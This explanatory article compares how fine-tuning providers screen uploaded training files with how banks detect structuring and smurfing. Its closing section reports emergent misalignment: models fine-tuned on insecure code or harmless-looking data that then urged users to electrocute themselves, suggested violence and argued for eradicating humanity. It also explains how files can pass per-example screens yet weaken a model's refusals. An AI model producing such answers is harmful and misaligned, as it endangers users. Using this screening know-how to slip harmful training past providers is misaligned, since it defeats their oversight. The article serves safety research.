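# Detecting harmful fine-tuning jobs built from individually harmless examples: what anti-money-laundering methods can teach

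## Fine-tuning services and how they screen uploads

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular job. Several large companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains one of its language models on them, and the customer gets to use a private version that behaves more like the examples. The simplest way to screen a file before training is to check each example against a list of forbidden content, such as threats or instructions for crimes. But some files make a model harmful even though no single example breaks a rule.

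Banks face a similar problem. Money launderers pass the proceeds of crime through a series of payments until the money looks lawfully earned, and each payment may look like ordinary business. For decades, banks have therefore searched for patterns across many payments as well as checking individual ones. Whether their methods can help companies that sell fine-tuning depends first on what those companies receive from their customers and what they already check.

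### From a file of examples to a custom model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, an introduction for developers from October 2026, uses the running example of an application that drafts replies to support tickets. Its makers could add instructions to every request they send to the model, which leaves the weights unchanged, or they could fine-tune the model on tickets that staff have reviewed, which changes the weights so that the model keeps to the right response format with less prompting. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on the weights, so a customer who can change them can weaken that tendency, on purpose or by accident.

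To fine-tune a model at OpenAI, a customer first writes a file in which each line holds a prompt and the response the model should give. OpenAI's sample file has ten lines. In each, a user asks about the weather in a different American city, and the correct response is a call to a weather-lookup function with that city's name. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* has a sample of ten trivia questions that a chatbot answers correctly but sarcastically. These examples are meant to teach the model the tone rather than the facts, and that takes repetition. Microsoft rejects jobs with fewer than ten examples, warns that ten are too few to change the model's responses noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. OpenAI has the same minimum and sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

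During training, software takes a prompt *x* from the file together with the desired response, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₜ and so on, and works out how probable the model with its present weights *w* would have made that response. The usual measure of error, the loss, is

L(*w*) = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; *w*)

which is small when the model finds each token likely in the light of what came before it. The software then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for a batch of examples at a time; on its automatic setting Microsoft's service makes each batch 0.2% of the file, so 20 examples for a file of 10,000. After one pass over the whole file, known as an epoch, it can start again from the top. The weights thus respond most to what the examples have in common. An oddity in one line gives them one small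 push, while an oddity that runs through a thousand lines pushes them the same way a thousand times.

Providers rarely need to change all of a model's weights to fine-tune it. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights unchanged and trains a much smaller correction to add to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it has about 131,000. Google Cloud offers the same kind of tuning for its Gemini models because the method needs less computing power and works with smaller datasets.

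A job takes minutes to hours. OpenAI then gives the customer a model ID, which the customer's software includes in its requests to the same API (application programming interface) that serves the ordinary model. The custom model's weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can withhold a model after training it. OpenAI also keeps the versions from the last three epochs, and the customer can use each one as a separate model. Both companies accept an already fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job, so one model may be the product of several files uploaded at different times.

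In reinforcement fine-tuning, customers supply prompts and a way of scoring answers, instead of prompts and responses. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, including their own Python code, and recommends dozens to a few hundred prompts. What the model learns depends on the scoring as much as on the prompts, so a provider that reads only the prompts skips an equally important part of the upload.

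Most customers want fairly routine things from fine-tuning. Google Cloud recommends ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses example prompts and responses, for classifying text, extracting names and other items from documents, and producing output in a strict format or the style of a particular trade. Customers also commonly want to reduce cost and increase speed, since a small tuned model can do work that would otherwise need a large one. Microsoft reports that CoStar Group tuned Ministral-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to run the home search on its property site Homes.com. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a customer wants to tune a small Gemini model for live interviews after reaching the limits of prompting.

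In April 2024, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since its fine-tuning service opened in August 2023. For Microsoft's service, davevoutila (2026) reported in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models. Staff could not read every file at that volume, so software has to do most of the screening.

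### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

A provider can screen the uploaded file before training and test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft documents both steps in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

The service first checks the training data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a certain severity, the whole job fails before training begins. The service then tells the customer which kinds of harm it found and asks them to fix the data.

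If the data pass, the service trains the model and then holds simulated conversations with it, as Microsoft does with its base models, to measure how often the answers contain harmful content of the same four kinds. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and gets a message that again names the categories and suggests reviewing the training data and resubmitting the job. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails at either step. It sets the thresholds itself, and a customer's content-filter settings do not affect them.

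Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its evaluation, deployable or not deployable, and does not store training data as part of it. Customers with confidential data have good reason to want this, but it leaves reviewers no record from the evaluation that they could use to compare one customer's jobs with each other.

Microsoft's customers can pause a fine-tuning job and use the partly trained model. A test run only at the end of training would miss this model, so the service runs safety evaluations on it before anyone can deploy it.

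OpenAI's checks are broadly similar but cover a longer list of harms. According to *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to training on images, the company scans uploaded images before training and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors). It then trains on the rest of the file, whereas Microsoft fails the whole job. The guide describes no scan of text.

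After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories:

- hate, hate with threats of violence, and harassment with threats of violence
- violence
- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
- instructions or encouragement for self-harm, and separately statements of an intention to self-harm
- instructions for illicit acts, for which OpenAI's example is how to shoplift
- propaganda, meaning praise or help for an ideology that violates OpenAI's policies
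- advice that violates the policies
- sensitive data and, as a category of its own, highly sensitive data.

Each category has its own pass threshold. A model probably fails a category when the fraction of its answers that fail OpenAI's evaluation is above that threshold, but OpenAI writes only that "too many" failures lead to a block, and neither company gives its thresholds in these guides. Failing one category is enough to stop deployment. The test measures how often a model gives bad answers to a particular set of prompts, not the worst answer it could give.

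If a customer's model fails, a message in the fine-tuning job's record shows which categories missed their thresholds. The customer can also fetch the results by category through the API. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to work on before retraining, and points customers to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, for ideas about what training data to add. Like Microsoft, OpenAI describes telling the customer the category of harm but not which training examples were responsible. This may leave an honest customer with little information about why a harmless file failed, while still showing a dishonest customer which category to worry about.

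For text, Microsoft's check before training appears to be per-example screening, which judges each training example on its own. OpenAI's image scan certainly works this way. Neither company describes a dataset-level audit, which would assess what a model would learn from all the examples together. The test after training is a behavioural check, which examines what the trained model does. It could catch harm that no single example contains, provided that the harm belongs to one of the categories and appears in answers to the test prompts. For example, a model that had learned to write software with hidden security holes would not fit any of Microsoft's four categories.

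### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* notice. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have trained will work until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the notice, and nothing there suggests that safety screening had failed or become too expensive. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer guessed that OpenAI was trying to save money.

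Microsoft, Google and Amazon still let customers fine-tune closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, but access varies. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, the base versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini retire in October 2026, after which new customers can no longer tune them. Existing customers can keep training until at least April 2027. New customers would be left with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and GPT-5, which Microsoft was offering to a restricted group for reinforcement fine-tuning.

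Google's service looks the most current. In late November 2026, its documentation still offered all three kinds of tuning for Gemini, and the worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the newer models may not be available to every customer. In June, the customer with the interview application saw only the Gemini 2.5 models listed as tunable. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

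All three companies also tune open-weight models. Google describes its service in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* (Google Cloud), and Amazon added two more open-weight models for reinforcement fine-tuning in February 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

| Provider | Closed models | Open-weight models |
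|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; GPT-4.1, mini and nano; o4-mini; GPT-5 (private preview) | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 and others |
| AWS | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro; Nova 2 Lite; Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3; Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b (reinforcement only) |

Other companies work mainly with open-weight models. The best known is probably Thinking Machines Lab. Customers of its Tinker service write the training loop, which is the program that feeds in examples and decides when to update the weights, and the company supplies the hardware. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of "Programmed Training", in which customers also write the loop and Microsoft runs the processors. Under this arrangement, a provider may never receive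 a complete file to inspect before training begins, because the customer's program can choose examples during training.

Screening protects most when the model is closed, because a customer whom Google turns away cannot tune Gemini anywhere else. However, the largest seller of closed-model tuning in the early years is about to stop offering it. For open-weight models, screening mainly denies the customer a convenient service. A customer whom Microsoft turns away can download Llama 3.3 and train it on rented machines, where no provider has to look at the data.

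### The argument in four premises

The case for borrowing from banks comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The harm lies in the collection and not in its items.
2. The collection leaves a trace that the screener can see.
3. The screener can find the trace without stopping too many honest customers.
4. Looking for the trace costs evaders more than it costs the screener.

If all four hold, methods built for banks can guide fine-tuning services.

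Banks' methods for detecting money laundering are relevant to fine-tuning because harm can lie in a collection of examples rather than in any single one. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 has done nothing wrong. Someone who deposits $9,000 every few days to keep a larger sum from being reported is committing a crime known as structuring, yet the two people's deposit slips may be identical. The counterpart in fine-tuning would be a file that passes any line-by-line review and still produces a harmful model. If a careful enough reviewer could always identify the harmful examples, providers could rely on better per-example screening instead of borrowing methods from banks.

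The trace of a harmful job might be a statistical pattern across the examples in the file. It might also appear only in the trained model, as a change in how it answers questions unrelated to its training data, or in how the job fits with others from the same customer. A bank sees amounts, dates and the names of the parties, and has to infer what the money is for, whereas a fine-tuning provider sees the full text of the examples. Unlike a bank, the provider can also run the suspicious job privately and test the resulting model before giving the customer access to it.

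The number of harmful jobs a method catches means little without the number of harmless jobs it also stops, because a provider could catch every harmful job by rejecting every file. The number of harmless jobs stopped depends heavily on how rare harmful jobs are.

The premise about costs applies once evaders know that a screen exists. They can change their data, try again or go elsewhere, but each option takes money or time, or weakens the harmful effect they wanted. The screener also bears costs on every job, and the great majority of jobs come from honest customers. When Microsoft waives the fee for a failed job, it treats those customers fairly but also pays for evaders' failed attempts.

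## How banks find suspicious patterns in ordinary transactions

Money laundering usually has three stages. Criminals first put the proceeds of crime into the financial system, often as cash (placement). They then move the money between accounts and mix it with lawful money to hide its origin (layering). Finally, they spend it on purchases that look legitimate (integration). The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that criminals launder 2 to 5% of the world's GDP each year, or between €715 billion and €1.87 trillion (cited in Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, 2026).

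To stay below a reporting threshold, launderers may split a sum into small amounts and send them through several other people's accounts, so that no single account shows the full sum. This form of structuring is called smurfing, and the account holders are called money mules or smurfs. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals often recruit young or financially vulnerable people for this with promises of quick cash.

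### Three deposits of $8,000

Suppose someone has $24,000 in cash and deposits $8,000 of it in a bank account each day from Monday to Wednesday. No single deposit is above the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one for reporting if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together, as FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* repeats for bank examiners. Three $8,000 deposits at three branches on Monday would therefore count as one $24,000 transaction, which the bank would have to report. The same is true of $8,000 deposits on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, because weekend deposits count towards the next business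 day. If the customer instead deposits $8,000 each day from Monday to Wednesday, no day's total exceeds $10,000, and the bank has nothing to report under this rule.

The depositor may still have committed a crime. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the federal statute on govinfo, prohibits structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

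The statute applies wherever the money came from. Someone who splits up honest savings to avoid the report commits the same offence as a drug dealer who splits up drug money. The authorities use the reports to find crimes they do not yet know about. If they first had to prove that the money came from crime, criminals could avoid the reports at little risk.

The statute does require a purpose of evading a report. A restaurant that deposits its $8,000 in daily cash takings every evening has no such purpose. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, and four other regulators confirmed that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects a crime. The bank must file one if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer wants to evade the reporting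 rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the department may raise these thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A bank cannot observe a customer's purpose directly, so it uses patterns of deposits as evidence. A fine-tuning provider, by contrast, can look for the harm itself and consider intent later, because a file that makes a model harmful does so whether or not the customer meant it to.

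### Rules over a time window

The simplest way to catch the three deposits is to add up more than one day. Banks and regulators write descriptions of known laundering patterns, called typologies, and banks turn these into rules for their monitoring software. For structuring, a simplified rule might use *c*ₜ, the cash a customer deposits on day *t*, and a window of *k* business days. The software raises an alert if

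*c*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + *c*ₜ > $10,000

while no single day in the window exceeds $10,000. With a five-day window, the alert comes on Tuesday, when the total reaches $16,000. A longer window would catch someone who waits a week between deposits, but it would also catch more people who simply handle cash. The restaurant would set off this rule every week.

Tariq and colleagues give other example rules, such as flagging accounts that receive many deposits in round amounts or trading firms that send several payments to high-risk countries within a short time. They do not publish any bank's actual rules because launderers could use them to avoid detection.

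Rules produce a large share of banks' alerts, and an analyst can easily see why a rule raised one. But they are weak against smurfing because many of them, as Deprez and colleagues explain, total the payments between each pair of accounts separately. If one sender pays three mules, the software calculates three small totals but doesn't combine them.

### Comparing customers with their past and their peers

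A fixed rule treats the restaurant and the structurer alike. The bank can do better by asking what is normal for each customer. A basic measure is the standard score

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where *x* is this week's cash deposits, μ is the customer's usual weekly amount and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amount normally varies. Suppose the restaurant usually deposits $40,000 a week, with a standard deviation of $5,000. A week of $40,000 gives a score of 0. If the depositor with $24,000 is a salaried employee who usually pays in $200 a week, with a standard deviation of $100, the score is 238.

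This comparison doesn't work for new customers, who have no history, and it cannot detect someone whose deposits have been suspicious from the start. Banks can instead take μ and σ from similar customers, such as other restaurants of about the same size. Tariq and colleagues note that regulators expect monitoring models to be free of bias, which restricts the use of data such as age, gender, race and location to decide which customers are similar.

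Customers can also be unusual in ways that no single measurement shows. Tariq and colleagues use an isolation forest, which handles many measurements at once. It splits the data repeatedly, each time on a random measurement at a random value, until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to be isolated after fewer splits, so the number of splits serves as a score for how unusual each case is. The method doesn't require anyone to label which cases are criminal.

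An anomaly score measures how unusual activity is, not whether it is criminal. Someone who has just inherited money will get a high score, while a launderer who imitates a busy shop may get a low one.

### GARG-AML: scoring an account by its neighbours

Smurfing is hard to see in any one customer's records because the pattern runs across several accounts. Graph methods represent accounts as points and payments as lines between them, then look for suspicious arrangements. GARG-AML (Graph-Aided Risk Grading for Anti-Money Laundering) looks for money that leaves one account, passes through several intermediaries and comes together again in another.

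The simplest version ignores the direction of payments. For each account, the software:

1. collects the *n* accounts that deal with it directly and the *q* accounts one step further away
2. makes a table with a 1 wherever two accounts have dealt with each other and a 0 elsewhere
3. calculates three densities, each the share of possible links that exist
4. combines the densities into one score between −1 and 1.

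The first density, *d*₁, covers links among the *q* more distant accounts. The second, *d*₂, covers links between the distant accounts and the direct contacts, and *d*₃ covers links among the direct contacts. In a pure smurfing scheme *d*₂ is high, because every mule passes money on to the same place. The other two are low, because mules have no reason to pay each other. The score is

score = *d*₂ − (*l*₁*d*₁ + *l*₃*d*₃) / (*l*₁ + *l*₃)

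where the weights *l*₁ = *q*(*q* − 1) and *l*₃ = *n*(*n* − 1) are the numbers of possible links, counted in both directions.

Take a toy network in which a sender S pays three mules A, B and C, who all pay a receiver R. To score S, the software orders the accounts with S first, then R, then the mules:

| | S | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
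| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *n* = 3 and *q* = 1. All three possible links between R and the mules exist, so *d*₂ = 3/3 = 1. None of the six possible entries among the mules is filled, so *d*₃ = 0/6 = 0. There is only one distant account, so *l*₁ is 0 and *d*₁ drops out of the score. The score is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. If A and B had also paid each other, *d*₃ would be 2/6 and the score would fall to about 0.67.

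Deprez and colleagues also place the same scheme in a random network of 20 accounts, and the sender again scores 1. For comparison, they score an ordinary account with three direct contacts and six more distant ones. Its *d*₁ is 0.4 and its other two densities are 0.33, which gives a score of −0.06.

An analyst can check such a score by hand, which helps when a bank has to explain its suspicions. But the score depends only on who has paid whom, not on the amounts or dates. A mother who sends money to three children, each of whom pays the same landlord and nobody else, would also score 1.

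Deprez and colleagues first tested the method on random networks of up to 100,000 accounts with smurfing schemes inserted. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC was 0.72. It was 0.88 when the scheme had no links to the rest of the network, but only about 0.4, worse than guessing, when existing accounts with their own ordinary payments served as sender, mules and receiver. Adding a decision tree that also used the scores of neighbouring accounts raised the AUROC in this harder case to 0.74, but the tree needed labelled examples for training.

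The two open datasets in the study are also synthetic. IBM researchers made them with a simulator of people, companies and banks, some of whose payments are laundering. The smaller has 515,080 accounts and about 5 million payments, and the larger has about 2 million accounts and 176 million payments. The simulator labels payments, so Deprez and colleagues had to choose what share of an account's payments must be laundering before the account counts as a launderer. The AUROC varies with this choice:

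| Dataset and minimum share | GARG-AML | GraphSAGE, network only | GraphSAGE with payment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 10% | 0.612 | 0.775 | 0.968 |
| Smaller, 50% | 0.662 | 0.815 | 0.961 |
| Smaller, 90% | 0.817 | 0.851 | 0.970 |
| Larger, 10% | 0.551 | 0.769 | 0.969 |
| Larger, 50% | 0.680 | 0.857 | 0.960 |
| Larger, 90% | 0.913 | 0.925 | 0.795 |

GraphSAGE is a neural network trained on labelled accounts, whereas the plain GARG-AML score needs no labels. The comparison covers all kinds of laundering in the simulation, including some that GARG-AML is not designed to detect. Even so, the score does well only for accounts used almost entirely for laundering, and very few accounts in the larger dataset reach the 90% mark. Giving GraphSAGE the amounts, number of payments and currencies raises its AUROC in every row except the last. A provider that audits fine-tuning data might expect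 a similar gain from using the content of the examples as well as the relationships between them.

Part of the difficulty comes from discarding some of the payments. Some accounts, such as those of utility companies, deal with so many customers that their neighbourhoods are too large to score. The researchers therefore divided the network into communities of closely connected accounts and discarded payments between communities. In the smaller dataset, this removed about a third of the laundering payments but only 4% of those in the sender-mules-receiver pattern.

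### Classifying whole groups of payments

GARG-AML scores individual accounts. Another approach classifies a whole group of connected accounts, known as a subgraph. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elliptic2, a large dataset for this purpose based on real Bitcoin transactions. Bitcoin suits this research because every payment is public, although the owners' names are not.

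Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, knows who controls some Bitcoin addresses. The researchers followed payments outwards from these owners for up to six steps. If a path led from a criminal source, such as a scam or a dark market, to a lawful service, such as an exchange, they labelled it suspicious. If it led from one lawful service to another, they labelled it licit. They then removed the known owners from the ends of each path and kept the unknown accounts in between. This tests whether a detector can recognise the middle of a laundering chain without knowing where the chain began.

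The dataset has 121,810 labelled groups, of which 2,763 are suspicious, inside a network of 49 million points and 196 million lines. The groups average fewer than four points. Bellei and colleagues tried three methods. GNN-Seg and Sub2Vec used only the links within each group and had AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.496. GLASS also used the surrounding network and reached 0.889. *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (2024), a later study on the same data, explains that GLASS marks which points are inside the group and which are outside before it combines information from both. In the test, GLASS found 245 of the 291 suspicious groups, with about three false alarms for each one it found.

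So the shape of a group was almost useless by itself, at least for groups this small, and the useful information came from the connections around it. But the researchers split the groups at random into training and test data, so groups near the same large criminal service could appear in both. GLASS may have scored well partly because it learned to recognise the neighbourhoods of particular services, which would help less with a new one.

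*Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an attempt to find laundering in Bitcoin transactions by looking for "short thick bands", a simple arrangement of payments around exchanges. Most of the bands were exchanges moving coins between their own addresses or to one another. The paper concludes that the network structure of unlabelled transactions cannot identify laundering without other information.

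ReDiRect, a method that Tariq and colleagues proposed in 2026, builds a group around every account and looks for unusual groups. It starts by narrowing the search, which a bank would do with its existing rules. In the experiments on real bank data, the researchers instead ran the method once, kept the most unusual accounts and ran it again on those.

Next, the software measures how closely each pair of accounts is connected. If account *s* has sent an amount *A* to account *t*, the weight of the link is

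*W* = *A* / (everything *s* has sent) + *A* / (everything *t* has received).

If a mule sends $8,000 of the $10,000 it has ever sent to an account that has received $32,000 in all, the link between them has a weight of 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. The link counts as strong because it carries most of the money the mule has sent, even though that is only a quarter of what the receiver got. The software then simulates a random walk from each account, which tends to follow the strongest links and keeps returning to that account. The accounts the walk visits most often become the starting account's group. Groups can overlap, which is useful because one mule may work for two gangs.

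Finally, the software computes features of each group, such as its number of accounts, total turnover and time span, and an isolation forest flags the most unusual groups.

Tariq and colleagues tested ReDiRect on real data from Libra Internet Bank, with 385,100 accounts, about 600 of which count as anomalies in the test. They measured what share of the accounts with alerts were among the 1% of accounts with the highest scores. ReDiRect's best version found 81.9% of them, and EgoNet, an older and simpler method, found 81.5%. ReDiRect's lead was larger at stricter cut-offs and on the much smaller set of accounts with reports, where it found 95.5% and EgoNet found 85.0%.

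The researchers also measured recall, the share of laundering activity found, on IBM's synthetic data, giving more weight to the accounts that moved the most money. At the loosest cut-off, recall was 71% in the version of the data with a lot of laundering and 35% in the version with little, which is presumably closer to what banks see.

### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

All these methods produce alerts, which are reasons to look at a customer rather than accusations. In the example of the three deposits, the time-window rule raises an alert on Tuesday. An analyst then checks the customer's account history and the bank's records on them, and may search public sources, for instance to find out who owns a company. If the customer runs a restaurant that takes in about $8,000 a day, the analyst closes the alert, as happens with most alerts.

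If the customer is a salaried employee with no obvious source of cash, investigators combine the alert with any related ones into a case, which might include Wednesday's deposit and similar deposits by a relative. An experienced investigator then decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report. For structuring, the decision depends largely on whether there is reason to suspect that the customer split the money to avoid a currency transaction report.

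The bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect, it may take another 30 days. FinCEN does not require a separate review afterwards to see whether the activity has continued. Banks that follow its optional schedule report continuing activity on day 150, covering the 90 days after the first report.

Analysts' time is expensive, so it matters how many accounts are grouped into each alert. Tariq and colleagues assumed that an analyst needs one minute per account. On the Libra data, investigating one of the 385 highest-scoring alerts would then take 103 minutes with an earlier graph method, 23 minutes with ReDiRect and 17 minutes if ReDiRect first discards 90% of the accounts. No analysts took part, so these figures measure group size rather than working time. A small group may also leave out accounts that an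 analyst needs to see.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

To measure a detector properly, a bank needs labels, or reliable records of which customers were laundering money, but it has few. After it files a report with the authorities, it seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. An investigation may take years, stay secret or never begin.

A bank's records of innocent customers are also unreliable. FinCEN does not require banks to document a decision not to file a report, and an analyst who closes an alert may be mistaken. Most customers never set off an alert, so nobody has checked them. If a bank treats them all as innocent when it trains a detector, the detector learns to ignore the laundering that the old system missed.

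A fine-tuning provider can label a suspicious file within hours by testing the model trained on it, but only for the kinds of harm it thinks to test for.

Researchers who study laundering have to work with substitutes:

| Test | Transactions | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| GARG-AML, random networks | Synthetic | Schemes inserted by the researchers |
| GARG-AML and ReDiRect, IBM data | Synthetic | The simulator |
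| GLASS, Elliptic2 | Real | Known owners at the two ends of a path |
| ReDiRect, Libra data | Real | The bank's alerts and reports |

Synthetic data have complete labels, but their designers decided in advance what laundering looks like. The same problem affects a small set of Czech bank records that Deprez and colleagues describe as the most common test for smurfing detectors. These records have no labels, so each team inserts its own laundering schemes.

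Datasets of real transactions can also have uncertain or missing labels. Elliptic2's labels rest on the assumption that the money did not change owners between the criminal source and the lawful service. If it did, the person who deposited it may have been an innocent seller. In the first Elliptic dataset, from 2019, about 2% of the 203,769 transactions are labelled illicit, 21% are labelled licit and the rest are unlabelled.

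The Libra results measure agreement with one bank's existing system, so a method would score lower for finding laundering the bank had overlooked. They also rest on very few reports. ReDiRect's percentages for accounts with reports are all consistent with a total of 22 such accounts. If that is the total, its lead over EgoNet at the 1% cut-off is two or three accounts.

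## How harmless examples can add up to a harmful model

A bank that suspects structuring can add up the deposits and compare the total with the $10,000 reporting threshold. A fine-tuning provider can't add up the harm in a file the same way, because the harm comes from what a model learns from the examples and so depends on the model as well as the file. The provider therefore needs one standard for judging the examples and another for judging the fine-tuned model.

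### A definition and a small example

Suppose that a reviewer, who may be a person or a program, sees one example at a time and passes or rejects it. Let *b*(M) be how often the model M misbehaves in some particular way, such as deceiving users, and let *b*(M, D) be how often it does so after training on the file D. The file is harmful in the aggregate if the reviewer passes every example in it and

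*b*(M, D) − *b*(M) > δ

where δ allows for the small changes that even harmless fine-tuning causes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, whose main aim is to predict such changes before training, use a test of this kind on 17 models and 32 datasets. For each type of misbehaviour, they ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training. They count the misbehaviour as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after benign fine-tuning. This happened in about 22% of their test cases.

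Whether a file meets the definition depends on how good the reviewer is. Microsoft's four-category filter would pass a program with a security hole, but a security engineer would reject it. A file of such programs therefore meets the definition if the filter is the reviewer but not if the engineer is, and a provider could deal with it by improving the filter. Methods from banking are most useful when even the best possible reviewer would pass every row.

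A small example shows how that can happen. Dataset A contains 1,000 replies to a magazine's readers. Half are about gardening and half about cooking, and each topic has as many formal replies as chatty ones. Dataset B contains 500 of the same replies:

| Replies | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, formal | 250 | 250 |
| Gardening, chatty | 250 | 0 |
| Cooking, formal | 250 | 0 |
| Cooking, chatty | 250 | 250 |

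Every row of B is also in A, so a rule that judges rows one at a time and passes all of A must pass all of B. Counting topics and tones separately doesn't help either, because in both datasets half the replies are about gardening and half are formal. But a model trained on A learns to use either tone for either topic, while a model trained on B learns to be formal about gardening and chatty about cooking. A screener can see the difference only by counting how often each tone appears with each topic across many rows.

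A chatty tone in cookery writing is harmless, but the same kind of pattern could do harm in replies to refund requests. Suppose the two topics are the neighbourhoods where the customers live, and the two tones are a generous and a strict reading of the refund policy, both of which the shop allows. The shop could defend any single reply, but a model trained on B would treat customers from one neighbourhood worse than those from the other.

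### Old bird names and insecure code

Researchers have found several ways in which real models learn more from a file than its rows seem to contain. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that it said the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

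This kind of result, often called weird generalisation, fits the definition well. An expert might notice that a bird name is out of date, but the name harms nobody. The resulting persona is more of a nuisance than a danger, though other harmless training examples have had worse effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that produced broad misbehaviour from aesthetic preferences, scatological answers and facts that imply a persona.

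The better-known cases start from flawed training examples. Domingues and colleagues describe the first study of emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

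Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning and meets three conditions: it arises on prompts outside the subject of the training data, it shows in content outside that subject, and it does not merely reflect a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not meet this definition just by giving bad medical advice, but it would if it also started to deceive people about other subjects.

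The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts outside those subjects eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned.

But the rows are not truly harmless. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the insecure code with a login program that pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command. Any programmer who knows about security would object. The flaw can also be factual. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training data with false facts in four domains, each at five levels of wrongness. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers had a model read the data and measured how strongly its internal activity pointed towards traits such as dishonesty and overconfidence.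 Within each domain, the activity pointed more strongly towards these traits as the facts became more wrong, with a median correlation of 0.80 for dishonesty.

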